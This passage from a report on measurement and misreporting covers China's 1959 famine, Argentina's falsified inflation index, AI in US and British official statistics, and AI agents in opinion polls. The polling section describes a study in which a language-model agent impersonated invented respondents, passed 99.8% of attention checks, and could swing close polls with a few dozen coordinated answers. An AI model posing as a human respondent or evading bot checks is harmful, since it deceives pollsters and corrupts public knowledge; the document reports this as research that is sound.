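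They attribute the odd pattern to how the state set its quotas, and give a small example. Two farming regions each need 100 tonnes of grain. In a normal year the fertile region harvests 250 tonnes and the poorer one 170. Planners set the quotas in advance, at 106 tonnes for the fertile region and 29 for the poorer one. Then a bad year cuts both harvests by a fifth, to 200 and 136. After the state collects its quotas, the fertile region has 94 tonnes left and the poorer one has 107. The combined 201 tonnes would feed everyone, but people go hungry in the fertile region, which grew more grain but is left 6 tonnes short.

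The real quotas were based on harvests from two or more years earlier, because the government often needed over a year to establish what a region had produced. Fixed quotas also served to discourage false reports. Local leaders sometimes under-reported to keep grain back and sometimes over-reported to win promotion, and they had less reason to do either when the quota ignored that year's report. In a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32% to 43% of the deaths to the quotas' inflexibility. They think exaggerated reports made the over-procurement worse, but that it could not have happened without this inflexibility, because a flexible system would have lowered the quotas once the harvest was in.

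Fan and colleagues reply that the system had been flexible before. When floods ruined crops in Hubei in 1954, the state reduced the province's procurement from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain in. In every year they examined from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse harvests gave up less grain. They conclude that the planners lacked knowledge in those two years. The two accounts overlap, since a flexible quota is only useful if someone reports the harvest truthfully. However, on Fan's account, truthful figures in the autumn of 1959 could have brought relief within months, whereas on Meng's the system would have been slow to use them.

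To find out who knew about the hunger, Fan and colleagues compared grain transfers between provinces, which Beijing set, with sales of procured grain back to villages, which provincial officials set. In 1959 and 1960, officials in the provinces that suffered most sold more grain back, so they evidently knew about the hunger. Beijing did not take less grain from those provinces until 1961.

The comparison would look the same if the government had known about the famine and chosen not to help. Some historians believe this happened. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports from the countryside and demanded still more grain. He cites the minutes of a March 1959 meeting at which Mao said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat, though other historians dispute what Mao was referring to. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History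 of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, also concludes from the state archives that the failure was soon obvious and was deliberately neglected.

Fan and colleagues find it hard to explain the reduced sowing if China's leaders knew the harvest figures were false. The reduction is strong evidence that planners believed the 1958 figures, but much weaker evidence about what they believed in 1960, because the sown area had already shrunk by then. If Mao did know by 1960, the later part of the famine reflected a failure to correct policy, and better statistics would not have ended it.

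### Why hunger did not become shared knowledge

Villagers could see the famine around them without official statistics, but they could not easily learn that the next county was starving too. The government kept peasants from moving away. In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, local leaders stopped refugees from leaving and tried to conceal the deaths. Newspapers were full of record harvests. The state had also closed the private grain markets, which can reveal a shortage without anyone having to risk reporting it, because a shortage in one place normally raises prices that traders elsewhere can see.

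Many villagers also expected help. The new government had promised to end famine, and some local leaders handed over grain because they believed it would send more when supplies ran out. Villagers who expected this help could mistake their hunger for a temporary local misfortune. Like Ann in Chwe's square, they were unsure what others knew, but for them talking could be dangerous.

Officials saw the danger of speaking out when Mao purged the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the Great Leap and the false reports at a meeting in Lushan in July 1959. Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, but Fan and colleagues say his letter to Mao did not mention famine. After Lushan, local officials went on reporting large harvests and hid the deaths.

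Even when bad news got through, it was easy to explain away. Peasants really had concealed grain in earlier years, so the authorities could take an empty granary as a sign that they were hiding it again. Others argued that if output had fallen, the cause must be lax enforcement of collective farming, which made a poor harvest a reason to enforce it more strictly.

Some accurate figures existed inside the reporting system. Xue Muqiao, who headed the National Bureau of Statistics, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them later. A few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. Beijing told the officials concerned to deal with the matter and checked by asking those same officials. Some months later they replied that they had dealt with it, when in fact the famine had grown worse.

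The economist Amartya Sen argued from cases like this one that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, and he contrasted China with India after independence. When newspapers can report hunger, a distant government learns where it is, and voters learn of it too and can punish a government that does nothing. In this report's terms, a free press helps with all three steps. China in 1959 had no such newspapers, and its people could not vote the government out. Sen also observed that India's press did far less about ordinary undernourishment, which killed many people slowly without becoming news. Proxy drift may often be slow in the same way.

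Sen's argument fits well with the view that Beijing lacked information, and it still holds if Beijing knew, since publicity would have increased the pressure to act. It fits less well with the explanation based on fixed quotas, because news reports in November cannot change a quota that planners set in the spring, though they can hasten relief in January. Meng and colleagues cannot separate the deaths caused by taking too much grain from those caused by sending it back too late, so their estimate does not show how many lives earlier publicity might have saved.

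China's eventual correction needed very little publicity. Mao learned of the disaster in Xinyang in October 1960. He asked colleagues to tour the regions and sent his own security guards to their home villages to report what they saw. The guards' careers did not depend on harvest claims, so they were a crude but independent source of information. Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province and came back convinced that the disaster was real. China's grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, and workers returned to the farms. Deaths fell to about 2 million that year, even though villages had less grain left per head than at any time since 1958.

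So China corrected the policy once a few powerful men accepted the facts, much as the head teacher who controlled the timetable could single-handedly stop the drilling. The government never gave the public an honest account. It minimised the deaths and ran propaganda campaigns that blamed the weather and corrupt local officials.

### Argentina's inflation

Argentina's false figures came from the central government. Inflation passed 12% in 2006, and price controls failed to hold it down. In January 2007 the government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people who computed the consumer price index. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) notes that before the takeover the government had tried to find out which shops the institute sampled. Statistical offices keep such lists secret because an official who has one can put pressure on only those shops.

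People noticed quickly. By the end of 2007, expected inflation in surveys had reached 30%, while the official annual rate stayed below 9.7%. Economists began to track small baskets of goods, and several provinces published their own regional rates, which differed from INDEC's. The government answered that these samples were too small to be representative.

The economist Alberto Cavallo found a way around that reply. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo 2013) describes a program that visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day and recorded the price of everything on sale. The program calculated each product's daily price change, averaged the changes within each category, such as eggs or milk (which had 781 varieties), and combined the categories using the weights from the official index. Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), published the results,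 using the methods that INDEC had used before 2007.

Between October 2007 and March 2011, the online index rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official series for the same kinds of goods rose by 8.38%. Cavallo recalculated several other statistics and showed that this gap had distorted them.

| Measure | Official figure | Recalculated from online prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual inflation, October 2007 to March 2011 | 8.38% | 20.14% |
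| Total price rise over the same period | 35% | over 100% |
| Rise in the cost of a basic food basket by March 2011 | 31% | 91% |
| People in extreme poverty, early 2011 | 2.5% | 6.69% |
| People in poverty, early 2011 | 9.9% | 25.9% |
| Annual growth of real GDP, March 2011 | 10% | 0.5% |

The recalculated growth rate is only a rough guide, because supermarket goods make up less than half of the consumer price index and a smaller part of the whole economy. The inflation comparison is much more reliable. When Cavallo ran the same kind of program in four other countries, the online and official rates nearly agreed. The online rate averaged 3.00% in Chile, against an official 3.19%, and 27.43% in Venezuela, where prices were rising faster than in Argentina, against an official 29.38%. Within Argentina, the gap remained when he used a second supermarket with richer customers, only goods under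 price controls, or only the basic foods that the government used to measure extreme poverty.

The official series still rose and fell at the right times. Both the official and online inflation rates dropped during the recession in early 2009, climbed in early 2010 and eased slightly in early 2011. Dividing each day's online inflation by three closely reproduced the official index. Cavallo suspects that someone altered the totals at the end of the calculation, where only a few people would see them. If so, the falsification was crude enough to undo. A reader in 2010 could roughly estimate true inflation by multiplying the official rate by two and a half or three, whereas readers of China's provincial harvest reports had no way to make a similar correction.

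The government also contradicted its own inflation figures. The GDP deflator, a broader measure of prices that few people follow, rose much faster than the consumer price index after 2007. If it had risen as slowly, official growth would have exceeded 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed. In both 2011 and 2012, the government raised the minimum wage by about 25%, roughly in line with the inflation it denied.

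By then the Argentine government had begun to punish people who published more accurate inflation figures. In February 2011 several economists received official letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with prison if they continued, and most stopped. Seven provinces, which relied on the national government for tax revenue, announced that they would no longer publish their own inflation rates. Shoppers still knew what they had paid for milk, but these measures could deprive them of a common figure to cite in public. The online index survived because Cavallo, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could collect the prices from abroad.

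Foreign pressure did not work quickly either. In 2010 the government announced that it would build a new index with the International Monetary Fund, but Cavallo judged that this was mainly a way to avoid sanctions. The Fund formally censured Argentina for its data in February 2013. The falsification continued until a newly elected president took office in December 2015. His government suspended the old index and introduced a new one the following year. Argentines had many other reasons to vote as they did, so the election does not prove that knowledge of the falsification ended it.

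The government's reasons for persisting are uncertain. Lower official inflation reduced what it owed on inflation-linked bonds, and a low forecast in the budget let it avoid sharing extra tax revenue with the provinces. Cavallo considers these gains negligible compared with the damage. He thinks it more likely that the government meant to hide a brief rise in inflation in 2007 and then found it harder each year to admit the lie.

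### Would people simply notice?

A common objection to the pessimistic argument is that if conditions get bad enough, people will notice from direct experience, whatever the indicators show. Both cases partly support this objection, since Chinese villagers and Argentine shoppers detected the problem early.

The objection is weaker when applied to shared knowledge. Argentines came to know together that their official figures were false, and the Chinese did not, although starvation is a far more intense experience than a rise in the price of milk. Argentines met the same prices in the same shops, could complain about them to anyone, and read about the false index in the newspapers. Experience seems to become shared knowledge when people can compare it openly and easily, and its intensity matters less than one would expect.

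Direct experience also gives poor estimates. The 30% inflation that Argentines expected at the end of 2007 was well above the average that the online index recorded over the next three years. They were right that the official rate was too low, but they could not have said by how much. A Chinese villager in 1959 could not have estimated the national harvest at all. Many outcomes that people care about, such as a slow rise in a rare disease, are never visible to one person because no one meets enough cases.

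In Argentina's case, the objection fails on correction. For years people knew the index was false, and knew that others knew, but the government that had falsified it controlled the only organisation that could correct it. Some adjustment was possible, as with the minimum wage. But the false figure still applied wherever a contract or law named the official one, so holders of inflation-linked bonds were underpaid even if they knew it was false.

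### What carries over to AI

China is the closer parallel to proxy drift. Thousands of officials each responded to a system that rewarded high numbers, so their errors all ran in one direction without anyone in Beijing having to plan it. AI systems trained on human approval could err in the same way, even without the officials' fear or ambition.

Recovery was easier in both cases than it might be with AI. The falsifiers, many in China and apparently few in Argentina, were identifiable people in official posts. A new government could dismiss them and, in Argentina, restore the methods that statisticians had documented before 2007. If AI systems shape an indicator through millions of survey answers, company records and news summaries, there may be no equivalent office for a government to reclaim.

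The people who falsified the figures also tended to know the truth. Provincial officials sold grain back to the villages whose hunger they were hiding, and some statisticians kept a second set of figures, which investigators could in principle have requested. An AI system that misreports may also contain the accurate answer, which the Alignment Research Center hoped to extract from its predictor in the vault. But a news feed tuned for clicks has never calculated how the economy is doing, so it contains no accurate answer to extract.

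Finally, these governments were careless. Argentina's let its deflator contradict its price index, and when a farmers' strike in March 2008 sharply raised online food prices, the official cost of basic food showed no effect. Inconsistencies like these gave investigators somewhere to start. Software can keep hundreds of series consistent much more easily than a few officials can. The supermarket prices gave Cavallo a sound comparison because the shops had posted them to sell groceries and had no stake in the inflation rate. An investigator of AI-optimized indicators would need data produced for an equally unrelated purpose, by people or machines that gain nothing from what the indicators show.

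## Official economic statistics in the United States and Britain

Government offices in the United States and Britain still measure jobs and prices mainly by surveying people and businesses. Statistical models have long filled gaps in the responses, and language models have recently begun to help sort the responses. How much AI shapes the published figures depends on which steps it has taken over between, say, a firm's payroll and the monthly jobs report.

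### How a jobs figure is made

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its jobs report on two surveys. The unemployment rate comes from the household survey, in which Census Bureau interviewers ask about 60,000 households, in person or by telephone, who is working and who is looking for work. The number of jobs added or lost comes from the employer survey, in which about 119,000 businesses and government agencies report how many people were on their payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

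The first figures from employers are published quickly and based on incomplete answers. Manning and Mance, who both work at BLS, explain in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that the agency usually has 9 to 16 days to collect answers before it starts calculating. According to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by GAO, the watchdog agency of the US Congress, about 60% of participating employers had answered by the first release in 2024 and about 90% by the third, two months later. BLS revises the figure in the second and third releases. Once a year it also checks its estimates against the records that employers file for unemployment insurance, which cover about 97% of all employment.

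Job figures can change considerably after they are first published. BLS first reported 187,000 new jobs for July 2023. It revised this to 157,000 and then 236,000 as more replies came in, and two annual checks led it to lower the figure to 184,000 and finally 148,000. An agency that never revised its figures would leave its early errors in place, so such revisions are not in themselves a sign of incompetence.

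Statisticians also weight the answers, because some groups respond less than others. Suppose young people are 20% of the workforce but only 10% of respondents, and that 10% of the young respondents are unemployed, against 4% of the rest. The raw answers give an unemployment rate of 4.6%. Weighting young people's answers to 20% of the total raises the rate to 5.2%. But if the young people who don't answer are unemployed more often than those who do, the weighted rate will still be too low, and nothing in the survey will show it.

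Part of the employer figure already comes from a model. New firms take at least a year to enter the sample, and closed firms rarely reply, so BLS estimates the effect of openings and closures largely from past data. This method works well in stable times but badly at turning points such as the recession of 2007 to 2009. It contributed to two large overstatements of employment in recent years, apparently unintentionally. BLS's annual checks lowered the figures by 0.4% for March 2024 and 0.5% for March 2025. The checks caught the errors because they use insurance records, which employers file independently of the model.

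### Filling in missing prices

The inflation rate depends even more on estimates. When BLS cannot collect a price for its consumer price index, it imputes (estimates) one. BLS's *Imputation* (2025) defines "home cell" imputation as an estimate from prices collected for the same item in the same area. "Different-cell" imputation uses prices from outside that group, such as those from other areas. "Carry-forward" imputation repeats the previous month's price.

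Different-cell estimates, which draw on prices from other areas, are usually worse than home-cell estimates because local prices can move differently. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported that different-cell estimates rose from 9% of all imputed prices in February 2025 to 36% in August. They have stayed near that level. BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) lists them at 38% for October 2026, with the other 62% from the home cell and none carried forward. These are shares of imputed prices, not of all prices, so they show that the estimates have become rougher but not that more prices are missing.

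Rents matter more than any other price, because housing makes up over 30% of the index. BLS imputes roughly 40% of the rents in its housing survey, about twice the share in 2000. In October 2026, 91% of these imputed rents were for occupied homes where BLS got no answer that time, and 9% were for vacant homes, according to BLS's *Imputation source for the housing survey, percent* (2026). Readers can easily miss how much BLS imputes, because every eligible home counts as used in the estimate, whether its rent was collected or imputed, as BLS's *Response Rates for the Consumer Price Indexes* explains. Researchers who tried other simple ways of filling in the missing rents got similar inflation rates, which is reassuring, although all such methods start from the tenants who did answer.

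The government shutdown of October and November 2025 showed how a bad imputation can distort a statistic for months. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) recounts that the household survey for October never appeared. For the price index, BLS carried the old rents forward, although it considered unchanged prices "an unlikely economic reality". It surveys each group of homes only every six months, so the error lasted until staff returned to October's group in April 2026. If rents were really rising by 0.3% a month, the rent index would stay about 0.3% too low for half a year, and overall prices would seem to have risen about 0.1 percentage points less than they had. BLS announced what it had done and when the effect would end, so analysts could allow for it.

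A machine-learning model could fill gaps more finely than these rules by using many more details about each shop or home. But it would learn from the past, which is risky when conditions change. Suppose firms' employment has been growing by 2% a year and begins to shrink by 1%. If 60% of firms answer, and a model trained on earlier years fills in 2% growth for the rest, the published figure shows 0.2% growth, which hides the downturn. If 80% of firms answer, the same model gives a fall of 0.4%. In a recovery, this kind of model would understate growth, so the published figures would be late to show the improvement.

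### Language models in statistical offices

The clearest use of language models so far is in coding, or assigning each written answer to a category. For example, coding places someone who describes her job as "helping people with their computers" in one of several hundred standard occupations. In 2012, software at the Census Bureau coded about 30% of such answers and clerks coded the rest. Gerard (2026), in *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully*, reports that with language models the bureau now sends clerks about 500,000 fewer cases a year. Lynda Laughlin, who heads the branch responsible for industry and occupation statistics, said the older software had performed worse as language changed and the quality of answers declined.

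The saving does not show that the model is accurate. Laughlin said agencies also need to know where a model's errors concentrate and how they affect the published statistics. Suppose a survey includes 1,000 translators every year, and a model wrongly codes 2% of them as editors. The count is 980 each year, which is slightly too low but shows the right trend. If the bureau then switches to a model that makes this mistake 7% of the time, the count drops to 930, and employment among translators appears to fall by about 5% in a year. Clerks make mistakes too, but hundreds of clerks rarely change how they code all at once.

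This kind of error would hardly affect the unemployment rate, since a person counts as employed whatever her job is called. But it could affect the figures showing which occupations are shrinking, and people would consult those to see whether AI is replacing workers. The bureau can guard against it by having the old and new models code the same answers for a while, and by sending a random sample of answers to clerks.

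British statisticians use AI mainly for research, testing and administrative support, and seldom for routine production, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Innovation and regulatory evolution* (2026). One tool, the Office for National Statistics' Survey Assist, helps code survey answers, much as the Census Bureau's models do. The regulator bases its finding on its own casework and says there is still no overall view of how much AI the British system uses.

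In a 2024 survey of 41 statistical organisations, most of them national offices, 46% were using or experimenting with AI to process data, and some offices were using or exploring it for imputation (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI and official statistics*). The 46% figure is compatible with the British finding of much narrower use because it includes experiments. Choi and colleagues warn that a generative model's output is hard to trace back to its inputs. This is a problem for imputation, because an auditor needs to see why a missing price was filled in as £3 rather than £4.

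AI may have more influence after statistics are published than while they are being produced. In July 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned that a growing share of citizens, journalists and policymakers get official statistics from chatbots, which can drop the date, the revisions and the notes on method. Someone who asks how many jobs the United States added in July 2023 might be told 187,000, which accurately quotes a figure that BLS has since revised four times. The OECD cites an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction.

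That 2025 experiment concerned articles, not statistics, and newer systems that look up the current figure may do better. Still, when first estimates are too high two years in a row, as BLS's were, leaving out the revisions makes the economy look better than it was. Smaller losses of information are already common. In the web version of GAO's audit, the automatic description of the response-rate chart is just "Chart, line chart" and a warning that AI-generated content may be incorrect.

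### Why weaker surveys invite more modelling

Far fewer people and firms answer official surveys than a decade ago. The table combines GAO's figures with the latest household survey response rate from Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* and response rates for the job openings survey from American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

| Survey | Main figure | Earlier response rate | Latest response rate |
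|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | Unemployment rate | 87% (2015) | 64% (November 2025) |
| Employer survey | Jobs added or lost | 62% (2015) | 42% (September 2025) |
| Job openings survey | Openings, hires and departures | 68% (2014) | about 33% (2024) |

The 42% is much lower than the 90% of participating employers who eventually answer because its denominator includes employers who never agreed to take part. The household rate fell sharply after the shutdown, and the Roosevelt Institute's *Thinking Longer Term While We Wait for News* still described it in 2026 as the lowest ever.

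Fewer survey responses make a figure less precise. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026) puts the margin of error on the monthly jobs figure at about 122,000, so around half of the changes BLS reported in 2026 were too small to distinguish from no change. In April 2025 BLS also relaxed its precision standard for the household survey. The survey must now be able to detect a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate, rather than 0.2, so a slow deterioration would take longer to show up.

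A low response rate can also bias a figure, if the people who answer differ from those who don't. BLS cautions that the rate is a poor guide to the size of this bias. Studies have found little of it in the unemployment rate, though the ones that GAO reviewed stop at 2021. But researchers who linked the household survey to tax data found that since 2020 it had overstated incomes, because of who was failing to answer. The Census Bureau then published corrected weights. In this case the error did make conditions look better than they were, and the researchers could detect it because people file their taxes whether or not they answer surveys.

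Ron Wasserstein, director of the American Statistical Association, told Straight Arrow News in May 2026 that BLS had lost a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009 and a fifth of its workforce in the previous 16 months. Fewer staff and fewer survey responses make estimates from existing data attractive, since they require no interviewers and nobody can refuse to take part.

In March 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics began using supermarket scanner data to measure grocery inflation. Like the online prices that exposed Argentina's false index, scanner records are a by-product of ordinary selling, and they are more detailed than what price collectors can gather. Some of the experts GAO interviewed wanted BLS to use payroll companies' records in a similar way. Officials doubted that it was feasible to put such sources directly into the monthly jobs figures. Government records usually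 arrive too late, private ones may not fit the official definitions, and a company that supplies them may go out of business. Payroll records also cannot show whether someone without a job is looking for one, which the unemployment rate requires.

Statisticians check how well a model fills gaps in survey data by comparing its estimates with what people report. Each cut to a survey therefore makes a model more tempting to use and harder to check. Some researchers are considering whether language models could simulate survey respondents. The OECD regards this as useful for exploration but not for representing the public.

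### The charge of rigging and the people who watch

The most serious recent attack on BLS did not involve AI. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau reported just over 70,000 new jobs for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. He claimed the numbers "were RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad. CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* notes that there is no evidence of this. BLS routinely revises its figures as more employers reply.

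The White House withdrew its first candidate to replace her, E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, after sharp criticism of his qualifications. In August 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who joined BLS in 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

A group of former officials and experienced users has been closely checking the data for interference. Erica Groshen, commissioner under President Obama, told Straight Arrow News in May 2026 that the group had seen no evidence of manipulation. John Sabelhaus, a former research official at the Federal Reserve, confirmed her account. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, also said he did not think anyone had manipulated the data.

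Groshen did not list the signs they look for, but the way BLS works suggests what they would be. According to Smith in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*, the commissioner is the only political appointee in an agency of roughly 2,000 people and takes no part in collecting or processing the data. Career statisticians do that with methods they have set beforehand. Anyone who wanted a more favorable jobs figure would have to change a method or alter the results. Changing a method would leave an unexplained departure from the published procedure. An invented rise in employment would conflict with the unemployment insurance records at the next annual check, and perhaps sooner with the household survey or private payroll data.

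The watchers also talk to current agency staff. Kathy Utgoff, a commissioner under President George W. Bush, said the staff "would revolt" at tampering, and Groshen expects mass resignations that the public would see. This monitoring works because falsifying a figure would require many people to cooperate and because outsiders have records that the falsifiers would not control.

Both protections could weaken. About a third of BLS's leadership posts were empty in January 2026, and Groshen fears that the agency could become politicized if its staff lost their civil service protections, as 50,000 other federal workers already have. In February 2025 the government abolished three committees through which outside experts and users regularly advised BLS on its methods. Sabelhaus also worries that inconvenient data will disappear. People looking for tampering may not notice a gradual loss of quality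 or an honest error in a model.

If one language model coded all the answers, an official could recode thousands of them by changing its instructions, without any clerk's cooperation. But an auditor with access to the model and the answers could rerun the coding and compare the results, which is much harder to do with clerks. Much depends on whether the agency keeps and publishes its models and instructions.

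People also have to believe an accurate figure before it can become shared knowledge. The share of American adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. Argentines largely agreed that their official index was false, but Americans could end up divided over an accurate one, with each side knowing that the other rejects its view. Groshen points out that people who distrust the figures stop supplying data for them, so an unfounded accusation of rigging can eventually make the statistics worse.

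### Measuring AI's own effects

Official figures provide relatively little information about how AI is affecting work. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin (2026), a senior official at the Census Bureau, summarises what the bureau has learned from its business surveys. In 2024, nearly all firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, and most firms that use AI to replace workers' tasks do so for only a few tasks. Jarmin thinks the bureau is much better prepared than it was for the computer boom of the 1990s, but he cautions that the surveys can hardly isolate AI's effects. Firms that adopt AI generally perform better on several measures, so a growing firm with AI might have grown without it.

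BLS plans to collect more detailed data by adding questions about AI to its survey of how Americans spend their day. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*, these questions will not start until January 2027 and will run for two years. A bipartisan group of senators also wants questions about AI in the household and job openings surveys. Federal data on AI and work lag behind private data, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*.

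Until then, researchers rely heavily on data from companies. Payroll firms have records of hiring and pay, and AI developers can see how people use their products. Anthropic, for example, publishes an economic index based on what people ask its Claude models to do, and it uses Claude to sort the conversations by work task. A government survey could not easily match that detail.

Such data are a weak check on AI's effects, however. A developer sees only its own users, so its records omit a worker who lost her job to a rival's product. It chooses what to publish and can stop at any time. It also has a stake in the results, though the direction of any bias is hard to guess, since investors may want to hear that AI does a lot of work while the public may prefer to hear that it replaces nobody. If the developer's own model sorts the data, a flaw that makes the model do a task badly may also make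 it record the task wrongly. Payroll firms are closer to the Argentine supermarkets, because they keep their records to pay people, but their customers are not a random sample of employers.

Some AI companies apparently want the government to do more of the measuring. Sabelhaus said companies had asked him to tell the government that better data are needed, and Straight Arrow News names Anthropic and Microsoft among those that want to know how their products affect jobs. The Department of Labor is preparing a portal that will bring together government and private data on AI. The portal will be more useful as a check if it shows the two separately, because a merged figure would hide any differences between them.

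AI mostly does not shape the headline figures today. The unemployment rate, the jobs count and the inflation rate still rest on answers from people and firms and on conventional statistical models. Language models mainly help with coding, and there is no sign that anyone trains them to make the economy look good. AI has more influence on how people receive official figures and on what is known about its effects on work. It could also shape the headline figures in future. From 2027, BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer the monthly survey online, partly to raise the response rate. An AI agent could then answer for a household, since no one would have to speak to an interviewer.

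## Opinion polls answered or simulated by language models

Opinion polls are more exposed to AI than official surveys because many pollsters already collect answers online, without an interviewer. They often use online panels, whose members fill in questionnaires for small payments, because other methods have become difficult. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026) that only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. Official surveys still get far higher response rates.

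Synthetic respondents enter a poll unnoticed, while simulated respondents are used by the pollster on purpose, so the two call for different remedies. The polling industry often calls both "synthetic", so a headline about synthetic polling may refer to either.

People learn from polls what others think, which Ann could not find out in Chwe's square. A parent who reads that 60% of parents object to a new exam learns that she would not be alone if she complained. If the poll wrongly puts the figure at 20%, she and the others may keep quiet. A wrong poll can also mislead governments. In Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026), the political scientist James Bisbee says leaders rely deeply on polls to understand the public mood and adjust their policies.

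### Synthetic respondents

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent to test whether AI responses to surveys could still be distinguished from human ones (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model, was given an invented person's age, education, income, state and party. It answered as that person and kept track of its earlier answers.

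Westwood tested the agent on 20 attention checks, which are questions that researchers include to catch bots and careless people. Respondents might have to choose a particular answer, for example, or answer a question about a detail in a passage they have just read. Westwood ran each check 300 times, with a new invented person each time. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. The whole study covered 43,800 evaluations, but most tested other things, such as whether an invented person's rent fitted their income.

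Some researchers use the opposite check, a task that is easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as writing computer code. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. It was less convincing on general knowledge, correctly naming about 75% of state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

When Westwood added one sentence telling the agent to favour the Republican Party, the share of invented people who approved of President Trump rose from 34% to 98%. When he told it to favour the Democrats instead, approval fell to zero. The invented people reported about the same mix of party loyalties with either instruction as with neither. Pollsters often weight their samples by party, but that would not remove this error, because the sample would already appear to have the right party mix.

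A few false answers can change the result of a close poll. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is a lead of 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the trailing candidate reverse it. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average. In each poll, between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have moved the new leader's advantage beyond the margin of error.

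Averaging several polls gives only limited protection. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls in which an attacker added fewer than 30 false answers to each of five samples of 1,500. That shifts each affected poll by about two points and the average of all ten by about one, which can make a narrow lead look like a tie. None of the five polls would stand out, because each shift is within ordinary sampling error.

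These calculations estimate what an attacker could do, and Westwood did not corrupt any published poll. An attacker would also need accounts on the panel, and the panel would have to select those accounts for the survey. Surveys that take almost anyone who finds them online are the most exposed. Westwood considers surveys that draw telephone numbers or postal addresses at random likely immune, though they cost more.

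Most people who send an agent to a paid survey probably want the money and don't care about the result, but their agents can still bias it. Without any political instruction, 56% of Westwood's simulated respondents preferred the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 and 38% the Republican. If such agents made up 5% of the sample in a poll of an evenly divided public, they would create a Democratic lead of about one point. Other polls that drew on similar panels would share the error. This bias would make a Republican government look less popular than it was. Agents would hide public discontent only if they were instructed to favour the government or did so by default.

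Evidence from 2026 suggests that few AI agents are answering surveys so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, funded by Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of these responses as probably not written by a person. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth supplier, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Even those may not have come from language models, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon of Prolific, the lead author, thinks they came from simple scripted bots, which have existed for decades.

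Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result, and that outsiders cannot verify it because the company has not let other researchers use the detection tool. Two authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The others are academics who said the company did not pay them.

In its own trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys that AI systems completed and none of the 124 that people completed. But the trial was too small to rule out a low error rate. A tool that wrongly flagged 2% of people would still flag nobody in a group of 124 about one time in twelve. Some of the responses it flagged at the 12 suppliers may therefore be false alarms, in which case the problem is even smaller than the study reports. Missed agents are the greater worry, because the trial used only five AI systems, including one that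 Prolific had built. The result does not show how well the tool would detect an agent designed to evade it. The study also used participants whose earlier work the companies had approved, so its results are weak evidence about less selective surveys.

Even if the rate of just under 1% is accurate, it does not rule out the attack that Westwood describes. At that rate, a poll of 1,600 could include up to 15 synthetic respondents, and 10 were enough to reverse the closest of the seven polls. But the attack requires them all to back the same candidate. If 15 unrelated agents split as Westwood's did by default, one candidate would gain a net advantage of only about three answers. The study is therefore fairly reassuring about agents that answer for money, but much less so about a coordinated campaign. Even that reassurance may not last, as Gordon said he would not feel confident predicting even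 a couple of months ahead.

For now, people who lie to qualify for paid surveys are probably a bigger problem than AI agents, according to both Gordon and Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who has studied survey fraud. Many real respondents also get help from AI. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used it to answer open-ended questions. These respondents may well agree with what the model wrote, but they might have raised something else if they had written the answers themselves.

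### A poll without people

In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a finding that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a New York company that simulates populations with AI, and Axios did not at first disclose that the respondents were invented personas. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, reports that critics objected partly because of the initial lack of disclosure, and that the episode made more people aware that consultancies, businesses and research institutions were already using simulated respondents.

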